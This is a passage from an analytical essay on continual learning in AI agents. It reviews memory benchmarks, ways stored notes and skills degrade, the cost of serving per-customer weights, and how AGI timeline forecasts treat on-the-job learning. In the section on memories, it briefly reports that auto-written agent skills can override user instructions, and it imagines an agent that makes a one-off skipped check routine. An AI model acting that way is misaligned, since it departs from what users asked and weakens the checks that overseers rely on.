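The best agent therefore achieved about a quarter of the improvement available to it. Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping everything in context works better than systems designed to manage memory. The results support this for the notepad and for ACE, which was also the most expensive method, at about $63 a run. But with GPT-5.4, Mem0 gained as much as the full history did, and the margins of error were wide. Each sequence also has only tens of problems. Keeping the full history has an advantage while it fits in the context window, but six months of work may not fit.

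A weakness of the gain measure is that an agent can score well on it partly because it does badly without its memory. With the notepad, Sonnet gained 18.2%, but its final score was barely better than that of GPT-5.4 starting fresh. In the database task, Sonnet with the full history often scored zero when it had to start fresh, and more of its gain came from avoiding these failures than from steady improvement.

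Gains were also uneven across tasks. Sonnet's sales predictions had improved by the third problem and stayed better, and its map of radio frequencies steadily filled in. Sonnet gained little in poker or the codebase, and almost nothing in the disease studies, where accidental correlations seemed to mislead agents.

To see whether learning persisted, Asawa and colleagues looked at the first problem after each change in the environment, before the agent had received any feedback on the new version. On these problems, GPT-5.4 with its full history and ACE both showed almost no benefit from earlier experience. Most of their gain came from repeated practice on one version. Sonnet with a notepad carried the most over to new versions but was slower to take in new information.

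### When earlier work is reusable

How much an agent can gain also depends on how closely its tasks are related. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, June 2026) tests agents on two kinds of task sequence. In compositional streams, later tasks are designed to reuse answers, evidence or working methods from earlier ones. For example, an agent might write a function that reads dates from invoices and later need it in a program that finds overdue bills. Naive streams combine tasks without ensuring that any of them help with the others.

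The tasks cover coding, deep research (finding and combining evidence from many documents) and language reasoning, and all the memory methods keep the weights fixed. One method, MemProbe, stores records of past work, general insights and reusable skills, and filters out experience that seems unreliable. The methods differed clearly in how well they learned on compositional streams but were hard to tell apart on naive ones, where gains were often small and memory sometimes made the agent worse. The same was true of gains and losses on separate tasks held back for testing.

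*ContinualSkillBench* also found that the gains depended on the kind of work. It has 100 connected subtasks in each of five fields. Agents generally did better when they worked through the subtasks in order, but the size of the improvement varied widely by model and field. These results suggest that the same memory system could be valuable to a bookkeeper who closes the accounts every month and nearly useless to a consultant whose projects have little in common.

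### Five assignments in the same role

The *Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, is closer to ordinary professional work. More than 50 specialists wrote 120 tasks covering 89 professional roles. Each task has five levels that build on one another, and the agent has to pass each level to reach the next. In one task, a team uses an old version of an open-source computer chip design. The agent first finds which later bug fixes affect the team's chips. It then uses that list to diagnose a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the old design, checks its security and writes a notice for customers.

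The exam compared 17 combinations of model and agent software. In the first trial, an agent could submit its work once per level. In the second, an agent that failed was told which broad category of requirements it had missed and could try again. The best combination, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 42.2% of levels in the first trial and 47.7% in the second. Across all 17, the median improvement was 5.3 percentage points.

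That figure combines the value of a hint and a second attempt, and even an agent that forgot everything between tasks could benefit from both. It therefore doesn't measure improvement over a fresh start. Measuring what agents learned from earlier tasks would require another run in which the examiners erased the agents' saved knowledge before each task. The paper describes this comparison but leaves it as a separate experiment, so its results are better evidence of how well agents do a series of related tasks than of how much experience helped.

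In the second trial, the median agent passed the first level of 62.5% of tasks but completed all five levels of only 8.3%. This drop doesn't necessarily show a failure to build on experience, because an agent that fails one level automatically fails the rest. Opus 5 passed 86% of first levels, then 66%, 69%, 85% and 70% of the second, third, fourth and fifth levels it reached. Its pass rate didn't decline steadily, although the tasks it failed early were probably the harder ones.

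The marking is also strict. A level has 27 criteria on average, and the agent must meet all of them. An agent with an independent 97% chance of meeting each criterion would pass a 27-criterion level only 44% of the time. Work that meets 26 of the 27 fails, but an employer would still find it useful, at least if the missed criterion was easy to spot.

The software around the model made a large difference. Six models ran in both Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw, two programs that let a model use tools and save what it has learned. In the second trial, the models averaged 28.2% with Hermes-Agent and 16.8% with OpenClaw. Better memory may explain some of this, but the programs also differ in other ways.

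### Whether stronger models learn more

In *Continual Learning Bench*, the more expensive models did not learn more than the cheaper ones. With the full history in context, Claude Opus 4.7 gained 19.5%, while the cheaper Sonnet 4.6 gained 25.4%. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6.2%, while the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash gained 16.4%. The difference between the Claude models could be chance, but the difference between the Gemini models is harder to attribute to chance. If learning improved along with general ability, AI developers could expect each new model to need less help on the job.

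The Continual Learning Exam had a similar result for feedback. Opus 5 improved by 5.5 points between trials and Claude Sonnet 5 by 13.2. Sonnet had more room to improve, but it also gained a larger share of the points still available to it, 18% compared with less than 10% for Opus.

A test of stored skills suggests that a model does need a certain level of ability before its memory helps. Fan, Steenhoek and colleagues (2026), in *Holding a Steady Course*, tested a memory system called KEEL on 166 tasks in 20 families, where each family contains related tasks of increasing difficulty. After every task, KEEL turns what worked into skills and what failed into lessons. These were the shares of tasks that each model completed:

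| Model | Without memory | With KEEL |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.0% | 65.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.0% | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6% | 65.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.3% | 28.9% |

Haiku, the weakest model, succeeded on 14 fewer tasks with KEEL. Fan and colleagues think it may have struggled to interpret the extra material or to work out what to record. Each model attempted each task only once, so some of the drop could be chance.

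Agents with the KEEL memory system completed 11.9 percentage points more than agents without memory, averaged over the second to eighth tasks of each family. On the first task, when KEEL had no stored lessons, it did no better than a simpler memory system, but it led from the second task onwards. Sol started almost 16 points ahead of Opus 4.6, but KEEL brought them level. This is good evidence for the view that notes can provide much of what learning on the job would.

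KEEL improved performance but raised the cost per task with Opus 4.6 from $0.19 to $0.80. *Agent Plasticity* (2026) accounts for such costs by measuring how much an agent improves on new tasks relative to what the improvement cost. An extra 61 cents would hardly matter to a firm replacing an hour of a bookkeeper's time, but it could matter a great deal for work that an AI does millions of times.

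### Memories that make an agent worse

Notes can become wrong even when the experience behind them was sound. Fan and colleagues cite research by Zhang and colleagues (2026) in which models corrupted useful memories by repeatedly updating them. The building firm's bookkeeper might note that a customer may hold back £500 until the builder fixes any defects. Repeated shortening could turn this into "ignore small underpayments", and the bookkeeper would stop chasing customers who really owed money.

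Rewriting a note can also improve an agent's current work but make its other work worse. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) compared memory methods on Gemini 3.6 Flash. GEPA, which keeps rewriting a single prompt for all tasks, lost an average of 4.3 percentage points when the tasks changed from one group to another. ReasoningBank stores separate lessons and retrieves one only when a new task resembles the task it came from. It lost 1.9 points, but improved about half as much as GEPA on the tasks it was learning. An agent with frozen weights can therefore still forget if its notes are overwritten, and if it keeps separate notes, it still has to find the right one when it needs it.

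A different risk with stored skills is that an agent may save everything it did on a successful task, including useless or harmful steps. Fan and colleagues also cite Dong and colleagues (2026), who found that automatically written skills can introduce faults or override what the user asked for. Suppose the bookkeeper once finished a payroll run by skipping a check that was down for maintenance. If it saved the whole procedure as a skill, it would skip the check every month.

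Asawa and colleagues often saw frontier models form a wrong idea early and stick to it even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong. Agents with the full history also made the opposite mistake, relying too much on recent problems and neglecting older ones that were still relevant. A simple rule such as "trust the latest evidence" would not solve the problem, because an agent, like a good human bookkeeper, has to decide whether an odd month is a new pattern or an exception.

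KEEL is designed to limit these failures by treating each claim in a skill separately. A new claim is provisional until a later task that uses it passes the relevant checks. If direct evidence contradicts the claim, KEEL hides it from the agent, and a corrected version must be validated again. Lessons from failure seem particularly valuable. With Opus 4.6, lessons alone raised the completion rate to 63.9%, while skills alone raised it to 59.0%.

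Checking for damage to old abilities also seems to matter. Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, studied programs that repeatedly revise an agent to improve its performance. The improvements built on one another only when the process checked that a revision had not made the agent worse at other things. Developers run similar checks before releasing a new model, but a small firm would need the agent to run them itself.

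### Changing the notes or the weights

*Continual Learning Bench* did not test methods that change the weights. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compared both kinds on the same tasks, with the same computing budget for every method, though on a model of only eight billion weights. One of its measures of forgetting is backward transfer:

backward transfer = average of (final score on a task − score just after learning it)

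The average covers every task except the last. If a model scored 70 on finance questions just after studying them and 45 after moving on to biology (again, invented numbers), finance would contribute −25 to the average.

The experiment moved from tool use to finance to biology. GEPA, which rewrites prompts, lost nearly all of its gain on finance. ACE's playbook followed the same pattern but was slightly more stable. One reinforcement learning method finished above its starting scores on finance and biology, but only the fine-tuning that kept the model close to its previous version avoided a loss on all three subjects. Methods that compressed the context into a small added component, or made temporary changes for each input, mostly stayed flat or got worse.

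This favours weight updates when an agent has to learn one new kind of work after another. But each method that relied on notes put them all into one prompt or playbook, and ReasoningBank's separate lessons should work better here. The model was also far weaker than Opus 4.6, and KEEL's results suggest that weak models make poor use of notes. A fairer test would compare a leading model that has a well-organised store of notes with the same model trained on the same experience.

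### Months of work and a human newcomer

The sequences in these tests are short compared with a job. The test in *MetaClaw* (2026) comes closest to a long period of employment, with 934 questions over 44 simulated workdays, or about two months on an office calendar. During the first 30 days, the agent gets 10 to 15 questions a day and sees how it did on each one before it answers the next. Its files stay in place throughout the day, and the workplace rules change in response to users' feedback. But the feedback comes much faster than in many jobs. The building firm's bookkeeper, for example, waits months to find out whether its estimate of an unfinished job was right.

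Feedback in these tests is also unusually clear. In KEEL's tasks, a program reports which checks the work passed or failed. The Continual Learning Exam's feedback is more realistic because it identifies only a broad category of error, as a busy manager might. But it still includes a verdict on whether the work was acceptable, always from the same automatic marker. A real employer may accept bad work without noticing, change her mind or never explain what she disliked.

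Most importantly, gain compares an agent with a fresh copy of itself, not with a person, as Patel's argument does. ARC-AGI-3 has human scores, but its games take minutes. The experts who reviewed *Continual Learning Bench* judged that a person could learn from each sequence, but they spent about two hours on each round of review, which is different from working through all 40 database questions or 90 radio scans.

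Giving the same sequences to human newcomers would make the results much easier to interpret. If people averaged 80% of the possible improvement across the six sequences in *Continual Learning Bench*, the best agent's average of 25% would be strong evidence for Patel's view. If they averaged 30%, that agent would already be learning almost as well as they do. If people learned no more from the disease studies than the agents did, we could infer little from the agents' failure there about what they lack as workers.

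## How timeline models and scenarios treat the gap

Forecasters can extend trends in coding or revenue, but not in how quickly AI is catching up with people at learning on the job, because nobody has given these learning tests to human newcomers. *AI 2027* includes continual learning as an event in its scenario. The same group's later forecasting model leaves it out, and the forecasters use their judgement to account for it when they adjust the results. Models based on computing power mostly ignore it.

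### Agent-2's daily updates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional company called OpenBrain through several generations of AI. In January 2027 OpenBrain starts training its new model, Agent-2, almost continuously. The model practises on video games, coding challenges and research tasks, and OpenBrain pays billions of dollars for recordings of people doing long tasks. Every day the company updates the weights to a version trained on data that the previous day's version produced.

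This is a limited kind of continual learning. Much of the data comes from exercises that OpenBrain chose, and the description doesn't mention customers getting their own versions. Agent-2 would gain skills through practice and share them across its copies, but it would not learn things specific to one workplace, such as which foreman to doubt at a building firm. In his comment at Dwarkesh Podcast, Kokotajlo called this frequent fine-tuning a "janky unprincipled solution" that better methods would replace by mid-2027.

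The AI 2027 scenario was never a forecast that everything in it would happen on schedule. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland describes a trade-off between being right and being detailed enough to be useful. The scenario's overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing. By publication, the team still thought 2027 was the most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later.

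In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, estimated that real progress was 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. It judged the section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", very accurate and the section on China's response mostly wrong. The review came too early to test the scenario's predictions about Agent-2's learning.

### A forecast of automated coding

In December 2025 the group published the AI Futures Model, which forecasts when AI will automate AI research and what will follow. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder. The project defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The original version estimated the date in four steps:

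1. Start with time horizons from METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate.
2. Work out how the horizon grows with effective compute, which combines the computing used in training with the efficiency of the algorithms.
3. Choose the horizon that an Automated Coder would need, and find the effective compute that corresponds to it.
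4. Simulate when a leading company will get there, given its chips, its staff and the help its AI provides.

Later stages cover research taste (skill at choosing experiments and learning from them) and then AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive work. The forecasters say they translate research ability into general ability only very roughly.

None of the four steps mentions continual learning, though it could affect several of them. If long projects require a coder to learn as it goes, the required time horizon may be longer, or the trend may flatten before reaching it. Research taste may depend on what a researcher learns from months of failed experiments. On-the-job learning matters most in the final stage, because an AI could hardly match top experts in every field without some substitute for what they learned at work. It matters much less for the Automated Coder, because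 a codebase records a lot of what its programmers know.

When explaining how far he trusted the results, Kokotajlo said he was unimpressed by most claims about what current methods cannot do, because AI had overcome so many supposed limits in the previous ten years. But he found limits in continual learning and data efficiency especially plausible, and would not have been surprised if AI had come only a small part of the way to human level in them. He also thought human-level learning might be only a few years away.

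He doubted that automating AI research would require either. A company could make up for data inefficiency by learning from all its deployed agents at once. Large file systems, regular weight updates and quickly built RL environments might make up for the lack of continual learning.

He then moved his median for the Automated Coder back by a year, to about 2030, and left a 6% chance that AGI would not exist in 2050. Lifland moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for possible mistakes in the model and shortages of data. He also moved the date by which he was 90% confident from 2062 to 2085. An unsolved learning problem could account for some of that long tail, but neither forecaster estimated how many years it would add.

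With Lifland's settings, the new model put a similar coding milestone up to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027*. About two of those years came from expecting less help from AI before it fully automates coding. Updated settings, slower growth in computing power and staff, and the computing power needed for experiments each added about a year. None of the delay came from a new view of continual learning.

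### What a time horizon measures

METR times people on the tasks it gives to models, so those people must be able to do the work from the instructions and files provided. This rules out tasks that depend on six months' experience at one firm. Suppose a bug takes the engineer who maintains a program one hour to fix, and takes a capable outsider five hours. If the task's length is based on the outsider's time, a model that fixes the bug gets credit for a five-hour task, though it has matched only a newcomer.

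Longer tasks come closer to measuring learning. Doing a month-long project well requires using in the fourth week what was learned in the first, so a model with a one-month horizon would have to keep its findings in its context or notes and use them later. But it could still begin the next project knowing none of them. METR says its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, which is too short to show much of this learning.

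No one knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs, either. Kokotajlo wondered whether a horizon of one month at an 80% success rate would be enough, or whether it would have to be 100 years. The longer horizon is 1,200 times the shorter one, or just over ten doublings, which would take about three and a half years at one doubling every four months.

The shape of the trend matters even more. Each doubling takes the same time under an exponential trend, but less time than the last under a superexponential one. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing this setting could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, a much larger shift than the four years from a dispute about continual learning. METR's own model has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model.

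Kokotajlo would like to see a comparison of how models' and people's performance rises with the time they have for a task. If a model's work stopped improving after a day while a person's kept improving for a month, a single time-horizon figure would not show that weakness.

### The revisions of 2026

In April the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's moved by a similar amount, which would put it around the start of 2031.

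The August update moved the dates slightly earlier again and reduced the model's reliance on time horizons. The AI Futures Project now prefers coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at leading AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the forecasters track uplift minus 1 and assume that it doubles at a steady rate:

months to go = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

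Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. That gives 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, and a date of roughly May 2028. Starting from 1.2, the top of the range in a METR study, would add a year. Starting from 4, the average that Anthropic's staff reported in April, would bring the date forward to about September 2027. METR thought its figures were too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff may well overestimate their own gains.

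Uplift is a better measure of the gap than time horizons because it already includes some of the time lost when an AI doesn't learn. For example, an engineer who has to explain the same thing to an AI every morning gets less uplift from it. But uplift covers only software. The forecasters' third method extends the trend in AI companies' revenue, which should reflect the gap more broadly, since other firms will pay less for an AI that cannot learn their work.

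A steady uplift trend might also not last. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, suggests that weak judgement and poor alignment may hold back automated coding. The trend already includes their effect so far, but if judgement and alignment improve more slowly than technical skill, they could become the main obstacle and slow the trend. Slow progress on continual learning could have the same effect.

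All three methods gave similar dates, which encouraged Kokotajlo. This agreement is weaker evidence than three independent forecasts would be, because the same people chose the settings and acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views. Their dates also now assume that AI develops as fast as technically feasible, so a delay caused by a government-imposed slowdown would not be evidence against those dates.

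### Computing power as a stand-in

In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra published a forecast based on "biological anchors". She estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI comparable to the human brain and, allowing for improvements in algorithms, when someone could afford it. Her median estimate for when transformative AI would arrive was 2050.

This method doesn't treat continual learning separately, but the choice of anchor involves an assumption about learning. One anchor was the amount of computing a brain does while a child grows up, and another was the vastly larger amount that evolution used. A forecaster who relies on the first assumes that developers will find an algorithm that learns about as efficiently as a child.

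*AI 2027* estimates that training GPT-3 took 3 × 10²³ operations, the same number Greenblatt estimates a human brain performs over a lifetime. GPT-4 used almost 70 times as many. Neither model could learn a job as a person does, so a lifetime's worth of computing is not enough without the right algorithm.

GATE, a model from Epoch AI, applies a similar idea to the whole economy. Investment buys computing, which companies use to train and run more capable AI. The AI automates more work, and the extra output pays for more investment. With its median settings, GATE predicts AGI in 2034. Someone who thinks the last tasks to be automated require on-the-job learning could set a higher computing requirement for them. That would delay full automation, but it assumes that more computing will eventually produce on-the-job learning, even if that requires a new idea.

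This is more reasonable than it sounds, because more computing power lets researchers test more ideas. Kokotajlo and his colleagues think that forecasts based on the brain's computing power have a surprisingly good record. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each used this method to predict AGI in the late 2020s. But those predictions will have succeeded only if AGI arrives around then, and a similar forecast by Hans Moravec in 1988 predicted 2010.

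### When one advance brings the other

The 2025 exchange between Kokotajlo and Patel shows that forecasters can mostly agree about current AI and still reach different dates. Kokotajlo expected a superhuman coder by early 2028 and thought it roughly matched the AI that Patel gave even odds of doing his taxes by the end of that year. They differed on human-like learning, which Kokotajlo gave even odds of arriving by the end of 2028 and Patel by 2032.

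The difference comes from the speed-up Kokotajlo expected from automated research, which *AI 2027* measures with a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 3, which Agent-2 provides at first, means OpenBrain's algorithms improve as much in one week as they would in three without AI. If full automation of coding began in January 2028 and learning was then four years away at the normal pace, learning would arrive in about 16 months with a multiplier of 3, in spring 2029. For it to arrive by the end of 2028, the multiplier would have to average 4.

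His date for learning therefore depends heavily on his date for coding. After he moved the Automated Coder to about 2030 in December, the same reasoning would have put human-like learning at around 2031, almost the same as Patel's date. The April revision widened the difference again. Patel's date does not move in this way, because he doubts that AIs that cannot learn well themselves would find the missing method. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he also says he expects progress to slow after 2030 as companies reach the limits of scaling, so the method could take much longer if it has not arrived by then.

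Some invented probabilities show how much this matters. Suppose there is a 60% chance that AI automates coding by the end of 2030. Suppose also that there is a 40% chance that researchers achieve human-like learning by then without help from automated coding. If transformative AI needs both, then:

chance of both = chance of automated coding × chance of learning if coding is automated

| Effect of automated coding on learning | Chance of learning if coding is automated | Chance of both |
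|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 24% |
| Some help | 70% | 42% |
| Almost always brings it in time | 95% | 57% |

Two people who agree on both starting figures can therefore arrive at 24% or nearly 60%. The 60% is close to Halstead's forecast, which gives a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030. The 40% has to be the chance of human-like learning without help from automated research, because if it covered every route, the chance of both could not exceed 40%.

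The answer would also be 60% if automated coding led to transformative AI without human-like learning. Kokotajlo takes both possibilities seriously, so we can't tell from his dates how much he relies on each. If learning on the job still looked years away 18 months after coding was automated, Patel would have been right about the order of events, even if that automation had come when Kokotajlo expected.

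### How long a new paradigm might take

Scott Alexander, who rewrote *AI 2027* in a more engaging style, gives a different argument against adding many years to a timeline to account for a missing idea. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten, he grants for the sake of argument that large language models can never become AGI. He argues that AGI could still be near, because the next big idea might come soon.

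He estimates the wait with Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will last about as long again as it already has. One version of the rule gives the chance of a new paradigm within *t* years as *t* ÷ (*a* + *t*), where *a* is the number of years since the last one. The transformer appeared nine years earlier, in 2017, so the chance of an equally important advance is 25% within three years and 50% within nine. For something as important as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% after about five years.

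Alexander does not mention continual learning. If continual learning needs an advance as large as the transformer, the same formula gives a 40% chance that it arrives by 2032, not far from Patel's even odds, and a 25% chance that it takes more than 27 years. But the estimate depends on the starting date. The next paradigm might solve some other problem, and no neural network since the first ones in the 1950s has learned as flexibly as a person. Counting from then, the probability takes more than 20 years to reach 25%. The rule is a good argument against being sure that a new paradigm is decades away, but it cannot establish when continual learning will arrive.

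Alexander expects the pace to be faster than the rule implies, because the number of AI researchers has grown quickly. He also thinks a new idea would spread fast. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but companies spent most of that time scaling up, and they now have the computing power they need. He expects laboratories to avoid risky alternatives while scaling works. If it stops working, he thinks they will spend a few months trying the proposals they already have, and progress will resume from where language models left off.

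That is less reassuring for continual learning, because scaling may never visibly fail. Scores could keep rising for years while models still carried nothing they learned from one job to the next, and laboratories would then have no obvious moment to change approach. A reader at Astral Codex Ten gave a practical reason for them to wait: each customer would need its own copy of the model and would have to start again whenever the laboratory released a new one. But laboratories also have good reason to work on continual learning before scaling fails, because it could keep customers from switching to competitors.

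Other readers disagreed about whether AI must learn as efficiently as people to have large effects. One thought the crisis would come well before AI learned that efficiently, even if it needed 100 times as much repetition as the fastest human learners. Another replied that nobody would keep an assistant who needed 500 to 1,000 demonstrations where a person needs five or ten. The reply is convincing for learning one firm's habits, but less so for tasks where copies of an AI at many firms can pool what they learn.

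### Later dates from surveys

Surveys of experts give much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median 80% chance that, before 2100, most of its expert panel will agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records. An expert who gave both median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40%, half of 80%.

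The institute's definition requires an AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. Many of those professionals have spent years learning how their organisations and clients work, so an AI would need to learn the same things or succeed without that knowledge. A frozen model could do most of the world's office work and still fail to meet the definition because of a few jobs that depend on such experience.

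The definition explains much of the difference from forecasts of automated coding, but the AI Futures forecasters and the expert panel also disagree about what happens after AI automates coding. The forecasters' later milestone, an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, is about as demanding as the institute's. In December Kokotajlo thought that even superintelligence would probably follow the Automated Coder by about a year and a half. Added to his April date, that gives roughly the end of 2029, some 20 years before the panel's median.

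The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. That is a good reason to expect earlier dates for the abilities that benchmarks measure, but a weaker one for jobs that require long experience, because most benchmarks start the model afresh on every task.

Forecasts also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of all occupations. Machines that could do every task better than people should be able to do every job, so a missing ability such as continual learning can't easily explain the 69-year difference.

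## What would change if models learned on the job

Continual learning is several advances, and they would not all bring transformative AI forward by the same amount. A laboratory could make a model's notes dependable next year and still have no idea how to make it learn as much from each example as a person does. The grades below are rough and assume that each advance arrives alone:

| Advance | Effect on the date | Main reason |
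|---|---|---|
| Dependable notes over months | Slightly earlier | Notes carry facts and preferences well, but practised skill less well |
| Routine fine-tuning for each customer | Slightly earlier | It needs many scored examples of similar work |
| Weight updates during use at ordinary serving cost | Somewhat earlier | Lessons would arrive sooner, but the model would still need many examples |
| Human-level sample efficiency | Much earlier | One employer's few examples would be enough |
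| Merging what many copies learn | Somewhat earlier | It helps most with skills that many employers share |

Reliable notes would probably do more to raise AI companies' revenue than to change forecasts of transformative AI. Kokotajlo already expects large file systems to make up for some of models' inability to learn on the job, and Patel doubts that models can gain skills from notes at all.

Some companies already fine-tune models for each customer. In November 2026 Inc. Russia described Trajectory, a start-up with 18 staff that retrains open models on feedback from each customer's work. Harvey and Rogo use it to teach models contract analysis and company valuation, tasks that produce many similar documents. The building firm, with 12 finished jobs in six months, has much less material to train a model on.

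Updating a model's weights during use would remove the wait for a training run. Baseten says its pipeline already gets a retrained model into production in about an hour. But if the model doing the firm's bookkeeping needs 1,000 finished jobs to learn which foreman to doubt, updating it every minute won't help.

Human-level sample efficiency would remove that problem. Patel's date for human-like learning is 2032, so if it arrived in 2027, his forecast would move about five years earlier. Kokotajlo's would move less, because he expects automated research to supply this ability soon after AI automates coding.

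### Why separate weights cost more to serve

A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the processors have to read its weights from memory. Suppose a model has 70 billion weights, which take up 140 gigabytes, and its processors can read 14 terabytes a second.

1. Reading the weights once takes 10 milliseconds, so a single user gets at most 100 tokens a second. The circuits that do the arithmetic are mostly idle.
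2. The provider processes 32 users' requests together. Each reading of the weights now produces 32 tokens, or about 3,200 a second, for little extra cost.
3. If each user has a separate set of weights, the processors have to read 32 sets to produce those 32 tokens. This takes 320 milliseconds, and the total falls back to 100 tokens a second.

Each token now costs 32 times as much, and the weights take up about 4.5 terabytes of memory. The example leaves out the temporary store for each conversation, which adds to the data read from memory in every case.

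Small add-on weights, such as LoRA's, avoid most of this overhead. The users share the original weights, and the processors also read each user's add-on. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) describes how a provider can still process all the users' requests together. If each add-on is 1% of the model's size, 32 of them take up 45 gigabytes, and each step takes about 13 milliseconds instead of 10.

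Real systems lose more speed than that. *PreFT* (Lanpouthakoun, Arora and colleagues, 2026) tested a model with eight billion weights and up to 32 add-ons, and found that with ordinary LoRA it ran at roughly half the speed it reached without add-ons. The paper proposes using the add-on only while the model reads the prompt. The model processes many prompt tokens at once, so the arithmetic takes longer than reading the weights, and an add-on slows the model only slightly. The model then writes its answer with the shared weights, but its temporary store still reflects what the add-on contributed.

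On a 70-billion-weight model with 512 add-ons, this gave 1.9 times the output of ordinary LoRA. After supervised fine-tuning, the models predicted new examples slightly less well than with ordinary LoRA, but after reinforcement learning they nearly matched it. Providers may also be able to offer several kinds of add-on. *Scute* (2026) served four or five kinds together and took only 5–17% longer to generate text than with LoRA alone.

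A small add-on can also store a lot of what a model learns. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that an add-on with three million weights matched full fine-tuning when an eight-billion-weight model learned maths by reinforcement learning. The training used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, which at one bit per attempt is about 320,000 bits, far less than three million weights can store. Small add-ons fell behind full fine-tuning on large sets of written examples, but one employer's corrections over six months would rarely amount to that much data.

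Training an add-on also takes little more hardware than running the model, while full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as much. So serving cost is a weak reason to expect a long delay, at least if small updates are enough. Practice still lags behind the research. Baseten lists choosing a different add-on for each request as an open challenge, and its researchers now doubt that continually merging small add-ons into a model is the right way to make it learn.

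### What 3,300 lifetimes of learning would mean

In his comment at Dwarkesh Podcast, Greenblatt compared a human lifetime, at about 3 × 10²³ operations, with the training runs of 10²⁷ that he expected soon:

10²⁷ ÷ (3 × 10²³) ≈ 3,300

If a developer found an algorithm that learned as much from each example as a person does, and used no more computing, one training run could fit 3,300 lifetimes of learning. In a 100-day run, each lifetime would take about 43 minutes. The developer would not have to wait for bigger data centres, and the model would probably go far beyond human ability almost at once.

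The estimate of how much computing the brain does is very uncertain. *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* cites a figure of 10²⁴ operations from Cotra's forecast, based on 10¹⁵ operations a second for 30 years, which lowers the ratio to 1,000. If the right figure were 100 times Greenblatt's, the ratio would be 33, so one learner would still get many lifetimes' worth of computing.

It matters more whether an algorithm can learn from as few examples as people do while using as little computing. If it needed 1,000 times as much computing per example as a brain, the same run would cover only about three lifetimes. Greenblatt himself thinks an AI that learned on the job might not quickly become superintelligent if learning from few examples took a great deal of computing. An employer might still be happy to pay for such an AI.

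The calculation also assumes that more learning keeps producing more ability. Human learning curves flatten, and nobody knows what the 3,000th lifetime would add. But a developer could use the same computing power for 3,300 specialists with one lifetime of experience each. Together they could do much of the economy's work even if none were superhuman.

Models would also need data to learn from. At Patel's 200 million words per childhood, 3,300 childhoods contain 660 billion words, much less than current models read. Records of people doing their jobs are scarcer. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) suggests having 1,000 people in each job record their screens and wear cameras, which would supply about 300 years of experience in four months. Knowledge specific to one role would take longer to learn, because the AI would have to shadow the person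 in that role.

Forethought expects automated researchers to find a learning algorithm at least as sample-efficient as people. It thinks AI would then learn most of the work in competitive industries within about a year. It grants that skills may not transfer from computer tasks to offices, but argues that learning algorithms usually do. A network trained on chess cannot play Go, but AlphaZero's algorithm learned both games. This is a good reason to think that each occupation won't need its own algorithm. It is weaker evidence about how fast AI would learn, because AlphaZero could practise in a perfect simulator, which a job like bookkeeping doesn't have.

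### One model that learns every job

Patel thinks AI could improve explosively even if it never automated AI research. In his "broadly deployed intelligence explosion", copies of a model learn many different jobs and combine what they have learned. He thinks the combined model might soon function as a superintelligence, even without further progress in algorithms.

In the version he takes from Beren Millidge, specialised agents do paid work and bring what they learn back to a "hive mind" model, which absorbs it in batches. The model's next copies start with everything the earlier ones learned. A copy starting as a bookkeeper at a building firm would already know about retentions, because other copies had dealt with them.

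Patel nevertheless expects the change to be gradual. Labs have good reason to release improvements early, so he thinks customers will get partial versions long before a model learns like a person. He compares this to in-context learning, which labs are still improving years after GPT-3. He also expects rivals to work out the method from an early version and copy it. User engagement and synthetic data were once expected to give the leading company a lasting advantage, but competition became fiercer.

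Rivals can copy a method more easily than they can copy experience. A company whose model had worked in 100,000 firms for a year would keep what the model had learned there. The size of this advantage depends on how quickly the returns from extra copies of the model diminish.

Patel thinks the first 1,000 AI consultants would each learn a lot and the next 1,000 less, perhaps following a power law. Suppose one copy gets half its tasks wrong, and each doubling of the number of copies, *N*, cuts the error rate by 20%, the same rate as in the earlier example of a human learning curve:

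error rate = 50% × *N*^(−0.32)

| Copies | Error rate | Mistakes that one more copy prevents per billion tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.5% | About 17,500 |
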